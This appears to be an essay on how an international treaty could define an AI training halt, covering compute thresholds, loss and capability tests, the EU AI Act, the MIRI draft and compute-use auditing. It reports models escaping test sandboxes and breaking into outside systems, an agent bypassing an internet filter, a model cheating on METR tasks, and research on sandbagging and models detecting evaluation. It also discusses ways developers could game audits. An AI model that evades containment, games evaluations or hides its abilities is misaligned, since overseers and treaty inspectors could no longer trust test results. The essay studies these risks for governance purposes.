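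If a treaty relies on checkpoint tests, it must set its limit below the dangerous ability. If the limit were exactly at that ability, the test that detected a violation would also show that a dangerous model already existed. The margin has to be larger than what a model can gain between two tests, and nobody knows that amount in advance. A checkpoint from pre-training also performs worse than the finished product, because it has not yet learned to reason at length or use tools. Testers would have to give it some post-training to find out what it could do, so the treaty must permit them a small amount of training that it otherwise prohibits.

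Testing models for dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's models escaped from isolated environments during cybersecurity evaluations in 2026 and reached outside systems, and Anthropic reported several cases in which its models got into third parties' systems during testing. A treaty that requires frequent tests of dangerous abilities would lead to more such testing, on models whose behaviour nobody knows yet. Testers could limit the number of tests by examining only training runs that exceeded a FLOP limit.

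The other reply to MIRI is that companies can forecast capability from smaller runs. How well this works depends on what they forecast. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* says the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its computation. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems. But on one reasoning task, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

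OpenAI now proposes to base shared limits on loss itself. Jakub Pachocki argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that all developers should adopt perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity is another way of writing the loss. For every token in a text that the model has not seen, testers record the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and then average the logarithms:

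log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A lower score is better. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37 percent, and a score of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

The Free Press Journal lists what OpenAI saw as the score fell on its main test set. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8, and after OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions came one after another. Pachocki concedes that it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be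 testing for them.

A company can therefore forecast a run's loss fairly well, but can forecast only poorly what the model will be able to do at that loss. This makes a clause that lists forbidden abilities less reliable. Mowshowitz warns in *AI #197* that AI will acquire abilities nobody had considered in advance, and that it is a mistake to expect it to do only the things on some list. A limit on loss needs no list, and officials could apply it to a forecast before the run starts. As with a FLOP limit, the drafters would have to choose the number, here 0.70, without knowing what a model can do at that level. But a loss limit has the advantage that it still applies when a better algorithm lets a developer reach 0.70 with a tenth of the computation.

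### How a result depends on the scoring rules

Suppose a treaty prohibits training any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. METR, which bases horizons on the time that skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve to the model's results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The clause has to state the success rate as well as the number of hours. With b = 1, a model that completes 24-hour tasks half the time completes six-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, so a government could describe the same model as having a horizon of 24 hours or of six.

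The clause would give conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR assessed in June 2026. In some runs the model cheated, meaning that it obtained credit without doing the task as intended. METR's post on the model gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores those runs. The training would have been lawful under the first figure but not under the other two. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. That gap represents more than two and a half years of progress at the seven-month doubling time that IFP cites, or about a year and a half at the four-month doubling time that Anthropic gives in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026).

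When a model cheats on a task, the tester cannot tell whether it could have done the task honestly, so neither side in a dispute would be acting in bad faith. The parties could settle the scoring rule while the treaty is dormant, but they cannot foresee every way of cheating. A limit of 24 hours would also be too high for the test to measure reliably. METR does not regard its June figures as robust, and its measurements stop being reliable at 16 hours, well below that limit.

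The software around the model can change a result just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve but that models could barely solve in March 2026. "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for the same model. Astra got 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the program that presents the puzzles and passes the model's moves back, and 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view. ARC Prize, which runs the test, treats the first score as the fair comparison between companies. Inspectors under a halt treaty would want the second, because they would need to know the most that anyone could get the model to do. They would need the developer's help to build the best harness, and a developer hoping to stay below the treaty's limit has no reason to give it.

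Loss also needs a detailed rule, though it looks like a simpler quantity. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different test sets and train on different mixtures of data, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. They also divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a 1,200-character passage into 300 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, its total loss is 240. A model that splits it into 400 tokens with an average loss of 0.6 has the same total. The two predict the passage equally well, but a rule prohibiting models with a loss below 0.7 per token would prohibit only the second. Drafters can fix this by stating the limit per character. They would also need a test text that every party accepts. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, according to Hindustan Times's *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Outsiders cannot use that code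 to check the numbers.

Loss also reflects only pre-training. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same score despite almost three years of work between them. A treaty that relied on loss alone would have treated them as nearly the same model. OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but this means the problems of scoring those evaluations remain.

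All these measures date from when companies wanted high scores. Under a halt, a company would want its model to score just below the limit, which is easier to arrange than a high score. It could omit the tested subject from the training data, then train the model on it after the inspectors leave. It could also give the testers a weak harness, or distort the model's probabilities so that its loss rises while its best guesses stay the same. Inspectors with full access could catch some of this, but the parties may not have agreed to grant it.

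The model itself may also score below its real ability on a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that models could follow an instruction to fail questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing as well on other tests. Neither experiment shows that models will hide their abilities from treaty inspectors without being told to. But Pachocki expects models to become more aware that they are being evaluated and current auditing methods to work less well, according to The Free Press Journal. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that fails to break into a test network may still be able to do it.

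### How long a test remains useful

A clause that names a test also depends on the test staying informative. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems maintained by Epoch, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). Epoch published a corrected edition in between, so the two figures come from slightly different sets of problems, and a treaty would have to specify which edition counts.

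If drafters in July 2025 had prohibited training any model that solves more than half of Tier 4, the limit would have seemed remote, because it was ten times the best score. It would have been out of date in little more than a year. Officials could still apply it, but every new frontier model would exceed it, and they could no longer use the test to identify a model much more capable than the rest. No one would have shown that solving half the problems is dangerous, so drafters could have chosen that limit only because it was far above existing scores.

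The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to build a scale that survives the tests it is made from. It uses a method from school examinations, where different pupils sit different papers and the examiners still have to compare them. Epoch assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the published results together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. A model at 150 should score 73 percent, one at 167 should score 94, and one at 180 should score 98. The benchmark hardly separates the last two, so Epoch adds a harder one with a difficulty of 165, on which they should score 55 and 82 percent. Scores from models that have taken both link the two tests, so the scale continues upwards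 after the old test stops being useful.

On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored about 126, GPT-5 (August 2025) 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) 167, according to Epoch's "AI capabilities progress has sped up" and "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026). A treaty could prohibit training beyond 170, say, or use the index as an input for updating a FLOP limit. Epoch recalculates the scale as results come in, so the same number could come to mean a different level of capability. The score for OpenAI's o1, for example, has moved from 142.3 to 142.7. Writing the limit as a distance from a named model would remove most of that problem. The disputes about harnesses and cheating in the component tests would still affect the index. It also measures general ability, so a model trained mainly for virology might be dangerous but have a modest score.

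Perplexity does not saturate in the same way, but no model can predict text perfectly, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. In Mint's summary, Pachocki warns that near that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in intelligence, so a margin of 0.02 that looks safe today may be far too wide later.

Companies can also reach a well-chosen limit sooner than drafters expected. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. If drafters chose 0.70 based on the earlier trend, the limit would still mark the same level of capability after the acceleration, as supporters of capability clauses promise. But companies might pass it before the parties had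 trained inspectors or voted to activate the treaty, and the prohibited models would already be in use when the halt began.

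## Combining a compute threshold with capability tests

A hybrid definition combines a compute threshold, which officials can apply before training starts, with capability tests, which measure the danger more directly. Under such a definition, officials usually use a model's total training FLOP to decide whether to examine it.

Heim and Koessler argued for this order in 2024. More computation tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each link is imperfect, and the errors compound. If each had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected computation with risk, the two would correlate at only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Heim and Koessler therefore want to use the compute threshold as an "initial filter". A developer who crosses it must notify the authorities and test the model, and the safeguards the model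 needs depend on the results. They think a crude measure should trigger only duties that are less costly and easier to reverse.

Other regulators already use a threshold to decide what to assess more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. In the EU, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users has to assess the risks it poses to society. Heim and Koessler would let a compute threshold trigger a few precautions, such as better protection against theft, before any test, provided the company can drop them if the model turns out to be safe.

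Later writers have questioned both steps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the EU and US rules relied on FLOP totals that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. A developer could therefore avoid the tests by understating its total. Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models, thinks evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti, who thinks that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model can answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Under a halt, though, a model may fail because its developer wants it to. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to produce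 positive evidence of safety, although they accept that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions.

### Three designs and their errors

Suppose a treaty sets its compute threshold at 10^24 FLOP and its capability limit at breaking into well-defended networks without human help. The drafters could combine the two conditions in three ways. Under "both", the treaty covers a run only if it exceeds the threshold and produces a model with that capability. Under "either", the treaty covers a run that meets at least one condition. Under "presumption", the treaty covers every run above the threshold unless the developer shows that the model will be harmless.

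| Invented model | Training FLOP | Can it break in? | "Both" | "Either" | "Presumption" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model (large, weak) | 3 × 10^24 | No | Not covered | Covered | Covered until the developer shows it is harmless |
| General-purpose model (large, strong) | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Specialised hacking model (small, strong) | 4 × 10^23 | Yes | Not covered | Covered, if someone tests it | Not covered |
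| Speech transcriber (small, weak) | 2 × 10^22 | No | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A rule that applies only when both criteria are met misses the hacking model. Developers can escape the rule by shrinking the run or hiding what the model can do. The rule also cannot stop any run at the start, when there is no model to test.

An "either" rule would in principle cover the hacking model, but officials would have to test the product of every small run to find it, and they would stop the weather model for no benefit. Small, strong models are a realistic worry in biology, where specialised tools generally need about a hundredth of the computation of general-purpose models, according to Heim and Koessler.

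With perfect tests, "presumption" would end up covering the same models as "both". The designs differ in what happens before the test, and when the test settles nothing. Suppose the compute threshold catches 90 percent of dangerous runs and 20 percent of harmless ones. Suppose also that testers correctly identify 60 percent of dangerous models, wrongly clear 5 percent and cannot decide about the other 35. Of the harmless models they clear 50 percent, wrongly flag 5 and cannot decide about 45. If size and test results are independent, the treaty covers these shares:

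"both": 0.9 × 0.60 = 54 percent of dangerous runs, and 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 percent of harmless ones

"either": 1 − (0.1 × 0.40) = 96 percent of dangerous runs, and 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 24 percent of harmless ones

"presumption": 0.9 × 0.95 = 86 percent of dangerous runs, and 0.2 × 0.50 = 10 percent of harmless ones

The whole difference between 54 and 86 percent comes from the undecided cases. The figure for "either" assumes that officials test every run. If they test only the large ones, the treaty covers 90 percent of the dangerous runs and 20 percent of the harmless ones, the same as with a compute threshold alone.

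### The EU AI Act as a working hybrid

The EU AI Act already uses a hybrid definition for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". As Heim and Koessler explain, a model falls into this class under Article 51 if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the European Commission can amend. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the model's capabilities and the number of users.

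Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model crosses the threshold or is going to. The provider may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. The Act therefore sets a rebuttable presumption that large models pose systemic risk, and it partly adopts the "either" design by letting the Commission designate small models too.

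The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A panel of 60 independent experts supports this work and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

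The office first used its powers later that month, when it sent providers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set, reportedly sent to the developers of some of the most advanced models, concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary tool, which the office can follow with its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient. Because the requests neither designate small models nor rule on a provider's rebuttal, they don't show how long either step would take or how much proof the Commission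 would demand.

A halt treaty could not copy these articles unchanged. A provider in the EU can support its rebuttal with test results because the Act lets it train the model first. Under a halt, the developer would have to rebut the presumption before training, using only the design of the run. The developer of the weather model could point to its data and show that it produces only forecasts. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable evidence, and if evaluations cannot certify safety, even a finished model might not provide it. The presumption would then amount to a ban on large general-purpose models, while narrow ones could still be allowed. That is roughly what supporters of a halt want, though regulators would find it too severe.

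Two of the Act's criteria would also work differently in a halt treaty. The user numbers in Annex XIII can't be used to classify a model before training, because it has no users yet. Heim and Koessler read "most advanced" as referring to a moving frontier, so a small model that equals the best of 2026 could fall outside the definition in 2029, though it would be no safer.

### The conditional treaty and the burden of proof

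In the conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and could add other measures. Public bodies would test the larger models, with access to their internal workings. The institutes could also demand a safety case, in which the developer argues from evidence that the risk stays below a stated level. Scholefield and colleagues make no exception for a joint international laboratory, whereas some other proposals reserve large runs for one. Tolga Bilge's draft would reserve runs above 10^23 FLOP for such a laboratory and prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

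Their recommendations do not settle what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. They then write that states should pause development if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts it on the institutes. With the invented figures above, the treaty would stop 86 percent of the dangerous runs under the first rule and 54 percent under the second. A standby treaty needs to choose one, because otherwise lawyers for a company in the middle of an expensive run will rely on the second.

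It also matters which country's institute decides whether a model is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues expect that an institute in the developer's own country may be the only one able to run the most sensitive tests, so other institutes would have to accept its results. In early 2025, China had no official national institute, and five organisations shared similar functions. The United States would in effect be asking Chinese bodies to declare China's best model dangerous, and vice versa.

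The parties would also need to agree on what "unacceptable" means, because two governments could accept every test result and still disagree about whether the treaty allows a pause. The Existential Risk Observatory, where two of the paper's three authors work, says the treaty was designed to address loss of human control over AI and leaves out risks such as mass unemployment and extreme inequality. Under the paper's proposal, the institutes could also act on malicious use.

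### The MIRI draft's presumption and exemptions

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues includes both compute limits and a capability definition. Article I forbids the parties from developing superintelligence or trying to, and Article II defines it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that capability, and it would be hard to prove that a company intended to build such an AI. Article II therefore requires the parties to presume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the limits in Article IV without explicit authorisation from the treaty's technical body.

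The EU lets a provider rebut its presumption about a model's capabilities. The MIRI clause instead makes a presumption about the developer's purpose that cannot be rebutted, so the developer has to get permission beforehand. This makes violations easier to establish, because inspectors need to show only the size of the run and that it was not authorised. A government cannot defend a secret run by claiming that it was for medical research.

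However, the clause also covers runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which need approval under Article IV. A university that trained a harmless model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP without getting approval would legally be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This matters because the draft provides for "Protective Actions" against parties that keep violating it, which may include disabling their chips. A dispute process is supposed to prevent unnecessary actions. Drafters could reduce the danger of overreaction by limiting the presumption to runs above 10^24 FLOP, or to developers who concealed what they were doing, and treating other lapses as ordinary breaches.

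The draft's exemptions soften this. The technical body can exempt some activities from the ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP. It can also grant the same activities a presumption of approval between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so that officials need a reason to refuse. These activities include safety evaluations and anything else that the head of the technical body considers safe. The body can pause a worrying run or a whole class of similar runs.

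### Whether a filter suits a halt

Heim and Koessler designed their filter for regulators, who can correct a mistake. If a small model is unexpectedly capable, the Commission can designate it afterwards and demand corrective steps. A halt has no equivalent remedy, because people may already have copied the model. Heim and Koessler also advise that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds, so they affect fewer developers. The MIRI draft does the opposite, since its ban begins below the EU's threshold.

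Whether a low threshold is reasonable depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous run than to stop a harmless one. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would stop 200 more harmless runs and raise the chance of preventing a catastrophic run by one percentage point. The lower threshold is better if the catastrophe would be more than 200 / 0.01 = 20,000 times as bad as stopping a harmless run. Anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will readily accept that it would be, but a government that worries mainly about cyberattacks may not.

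Improvements made after pre-training are another reason to set the threshold low. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as using five to twenty times the pre-training compute would. They suggest a margin of about a factor of ten for improvements that researchers have yet to discover. If drafters believe that models become dangerous at around 10^25 FLOP, this margin puts the threshold at 10^24 FLOP.

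Supporters of a low threshold can answer the complaint about harmless runs by offering generous exemptions, but these can also release a dangerous run. Without exemptions, the lower threshold is worthwhile only if a catastrophe is at least 200 / 0.01 = 20,000 times as bad as blocking one run. If exemptions release 150 of the 200 runs, that ratio falls to 50 / 0.01 = 5,000. But if they also cut the gain in safety from one percentage point to 0.2, it rises to 50 / 0.002 = 25,000, which is worse than having no exemptions. The value of exemptions therefore depends on how well officials can distinguish dangerous runs from harmless ones using only the applications, before anyone can test the model.

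That gives officials a lot of discretion. Because the draft requires both governments to agree, an American inspector could block a Chinese medical model for commercial reasons and call it caution, and a Chinese inspector could do the same to an American model. The two governments could also trade exemptions, each approving a doubtful training run by the other.

Delay is easier to estimate. If developers submit 15 runs a month and inspectors can examine 10, 60 runs will be waiting after a year, and a new applicant will wait six months. A company can survive that delay, but a doctoral student may not finish the project. Hiring more inspectors would help if both governments could find enough people who understand training code and don't work for the companies under inspection.

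Exempting models by their type of output, as the Commission's filter does, would reduce both problems. Exempting "medical technology" is much riskier, because a company could train a general language model and describe it as a medical assistant. For all other models, the treaty should specify what happens if reviewers don't respond in time. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the 30-day rule from *If Anyone Builds It*, which treats silence as approval, could spare most universities a long wait. Above 10^24, a missed deadline or an inconclusive review should count as refusal, since those are the runs the halt is meant to stop.

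None of this catches a small but capable model trained with less compute than the filter, and the MIRI draft provides no oversight of individual runs under 10^22 FLOP. A power of designation like the EU's would let the parties forbid further training of such a model once someone discovers it. They could also order its developer to secure the parameters, but that would achieve little if the developer had already published them.

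## Defining the halt by what the chips are used for

A use-based definition would prohibit a kind of chip use, such as research that improves models, whatever the size of any single run. It would therefore cover the small, capable model that a FLOP filter misses. Officials would measure the share of a company's computing capacity that goes into improving models, and a halt would require that share to fall to zero or close to it.

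This position gained ground in 2026. In June, felipecalerof argued in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* for layered restrictions on the compute used for AI research, because an outright pause does not give society the most time at the capability levels where it needs it. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies move resources away from the riskiest research once automated AI research passes a danger threshold, though they were unsure whether the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks. By December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* was treating limits on compute, or on the use of AI to automate AI research, as the most representative case for pacing. All three discuss slowing AI down, so a treaty drafter would have to adapt their ideas to a halt.

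The main argument for a use-based definition is that much of what improves a model happens outside the largest run. When Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks on 30 November, smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that it would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A ban on large runs alone would also let such research continue. A ban on capabilities research would stop the experiments, the failed attempts, the generation of training data and the post-training as well as the large runs. It would also settle some of the disputes over counting compute, since twenty runs of 10^23 FLOP are research whether the treaty counts by run or by project.

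### What companies stopped in 2026

AI companies already describe their pauses by the activity they stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August, according to "Path to Astra". Anthropic reported on 31 August, in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings where a model practises tasks) for several weeks.

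In September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on its internet access during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (Press Trust of India, September 2026).

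The reported wordings depend on the purpose of the training, the risk of the task or the use of tools, and none contains a FLOP number. The company decides for itself what falls under each category. This can work when no rival is looking for loopholes, but under a treaty, a developer could relabel deployment-focused training as research and continue.

OpenAI's September wording is also ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, all training of the most capable models has to stop. If it applies to all three activities, pre-training may continue, because a model learning to predict text uses no tools. The press reported a pause in training, but a company with a half-finished run would argue that the wording allows pre-training.

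### Reserving compute for customers

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about the future of AI, has tried to quantify permitted use. On 5 August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues set out four tentative options for US law in *How to pace the US frontier*. They think these options are also promising for an international agreement.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap until rules that allow training to resume are ready. They think the US government could impose pacing on US companies today with little setup, though preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

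Under their second option, companies would have to use at least, say, 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for transparent safety work, and regulators would adjust these minimums as they measured capabilities. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the percentages. Companies would have to publish all the code and outputs from the safety work, with limited exceptions, so auditors would not have to decide whether a project really concerned safety. A company has little reason to use this work to get ahead of competitors who can read it, and outsiders would notice a flagrant violation. However, if a safety project produced a better training method, publication would give it to everyone, including developers outside the treaty.

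These minimums leave 5 percent of compute for everything else, which is still a lot. For a company with 100,000 H100s, that is 5,000 chips. At 10^15 operations per second each, the speed used for MIRI's lower limit, they would perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. If the company doubles its chips, the same 5 percent allows twice as much research. A treaty that used this option would therefore need a FLOP limit on single runs as well, or a fixed number of chip-hours in place of a percentage.

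Requiring 100 percent inference removes the research allowance, but compute can still grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a pause between two leading AI powers, notes that this growth continues while both sides comply, so a secret project would reach the frozen frontier sooner. If a country's chips doubled every year, a secret project that needed eight months at the start of the halt would need about one month three years later, assuming it could use the same fraction of the chips and the work could be divided perfectly among them. The paper concludes that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance. A halt that lets companies keep running their chips and buy more reduces that time every year.

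The third option would let a company use a model for AI research only if the model had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Anthropic has adopted a much weaker version, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It bars any new model that advances the frontier from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. A rule of this kind could slow the automation of research, but it would leave training legal.

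Lifland and colleagues' fourth option is a cap on risk, for instance less than 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as estimated by independent assessors. They consider it the best regime if a government could run it well, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods, but they acknowledge that the estimates would be subjective. A company that stayed just under the cap could accumulate a risk of about 11 percent over a year (1 − 0.99^12). The United States and China would probably struggle to agree on whether a company's monthly risk was 0.9 or 1.1 percent.

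### Logging and classifying every workload

Any rule about shares requires someone to account for all of a company's chips. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) described a way to do this. Dean and Larsen had also both worked on the August options.

The company first logs every workload in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For research, the log also points to the code and datasets, any jobs the workload started, and any AI agent that launched it. For inference, the log records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output will feed into training. It includes a transcript unless the customer has a contract under which the company keeps no data.

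The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. It uses AI and human classifiers to sort the workloads into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count as capabilities work anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. That covers training more capable models, experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, and any internal inference that serves these purposes. The company also estimates how much of its compute is idle.

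In one example, a company under no restrictions uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 19 percent for customers, and another 2 percent for customer requests whose results it later trains on. The summary's capabilities total of 66 percent appears to include that 2 percent. Safeguard classifiers and other research take 4 percent each, and 7 percent is idle. In a second example, with pacing, customers receive 51 percent and capabilities work falls to 20 percent, which a halt would have to bring down to zero.

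The third step is disclosure, perhaps every two weeks. The company publishes its allocation, its methods, an estimated error rate, and descriptions of about 30 projects picked at random, in proportion to the compute they used, from those it classed as non-capabilities work. If a tenth of the compute in that class went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one such project appears among the 30 is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 percent. If only a fiftieth did, the chance is about 45 percent. Readers can recognise such a project only if its description is honest enough.

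Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real liability, for example by making the allocation part of a company's financial disclosures. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check their own staff to avoid accidentally signing a false statement.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. The attacks that worry them most include using compute outside the company and misclassifying capabilities work. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, it would be tolerable in a slowdown that cuts capabilities work from 66 percent to 20 percent. But it is more than the 5 percent that Lifland and colleagues' second option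 leaves free. In a halt that permits no capabilities work, a company with 100,000 chips might keep 6,000 of them on prohibited research without the auditors noticing.

Dean and Larsen also admit that it is "hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities work and that there are many edge cases. They don't think the exact definition matters much, as long as a company cannot use its permitted internal compute in ways that greatly improve capabilities. That standard is sensible for an auditor who can ask questions and use judgement, but it is much less useful in a treaty, where a government accused of a breach will insist on the exact words. Suppose researchers study why a model makes errors when it writes code, to prevent security flaws. Their findings will probably also help to train models that code better. A rule against any improvement in capabilities would make their work illegal, while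 a rule against large improvements would require someone to predict how much the findings will improve capabilities.

### When customer service feeds training

Inference is harder to classify than it looks. A company knows which requests came from customers, but inference can also produce training data, as it does in reinforcement learning. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* suggests that this could even become a form of recursive self-improvement, in which a model works at length on problems, developers train its successor on the results, and the cycle repeats.

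Dean and Larsen's 2 percent category is meant to cover customer conversations that the company trains on or paraphrases for training. The company may not yet know which conversations those will be when it writes its fortnightly report. It can answer a customer in March, count the work as service, and decide in September to train on the transcript, which makes the March figures wrong.

A halt that permits only inference postpones this problem, but companies could still store years of conversations and train on them as soon as the halt ended. To prevent a sudden jump in capabilities at that point, the treaty has to restrict which data companies may keep for later training. Contracts that forbid a company to retain customers' data would help, but they also leave the auditor without a transcript to check.

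The word "external" also leaves a loophole. A company's customer may be another AI developer, or a new firm founded by the company's former researchers, and may use the model to design training methods. The company would log this as serving customers. The treaty would have to prohibit capabilities research by customers as well, and inspectors would need to see the customer's own chips or read the customer's requests to the model.

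### How much inspectors would need to see

The strongest objection to use-based definitions is how much access inspectors need to enforce them. A company can sometimes use its total computation to prove that it complied with a FLOP limit. That wouldn't work for a limit on research, since even a few chips might be doing prohibited work. Choussat and Khoja think the on-site inspectors they propose could enforce even a ban on autonomous AI research, but China may not agree to admit them.

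Lawfare describes a less intrusive approach, in which both governments inspect checking software before it runs on confidential data. Unlike a human inspector, who cannot forget what he has seen, the software need not store or transmit anything beyond what the task requires. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how such mutual inspection could work. The approach protects secrets, but both governments must still agree on a definition of capabilities research for the software to apply.

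A complete ban on training is easier to check than a quota, because inspectors only need to confirm that the chips were running approved models. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) lists several technical methods for doing this. In sampled recomputation, inspectors pick some of the logged requests at random, run them again on the approved model and compare the outputs. A company can also supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that it performed a computation correctly but doesn't reveal the data. With either method, inspectors must also check for computation that the company never declared.

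Lui warns against putting most technical and political effort into these tools. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed restrictions, which is arguably harder but would let some training continue. Almost every proposal exempts some training, such as medical models or safety research. If governments spend a standby treaty's dormant years developing only inference checks, they may have no way to supervise the exempt training when the halt begins.

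*The Closing Window* (2026) considers what states could do if monitoring failed, or if they suspected that it might. They could demand full visibility into every workload. As a last resort, they could switch off their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, but losing the economic benefits of inference would make restraint much more expensive. A treaty could name this fallback in advance so that a dispute about monitoring does not end the halt.

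### Building the definition into the chip

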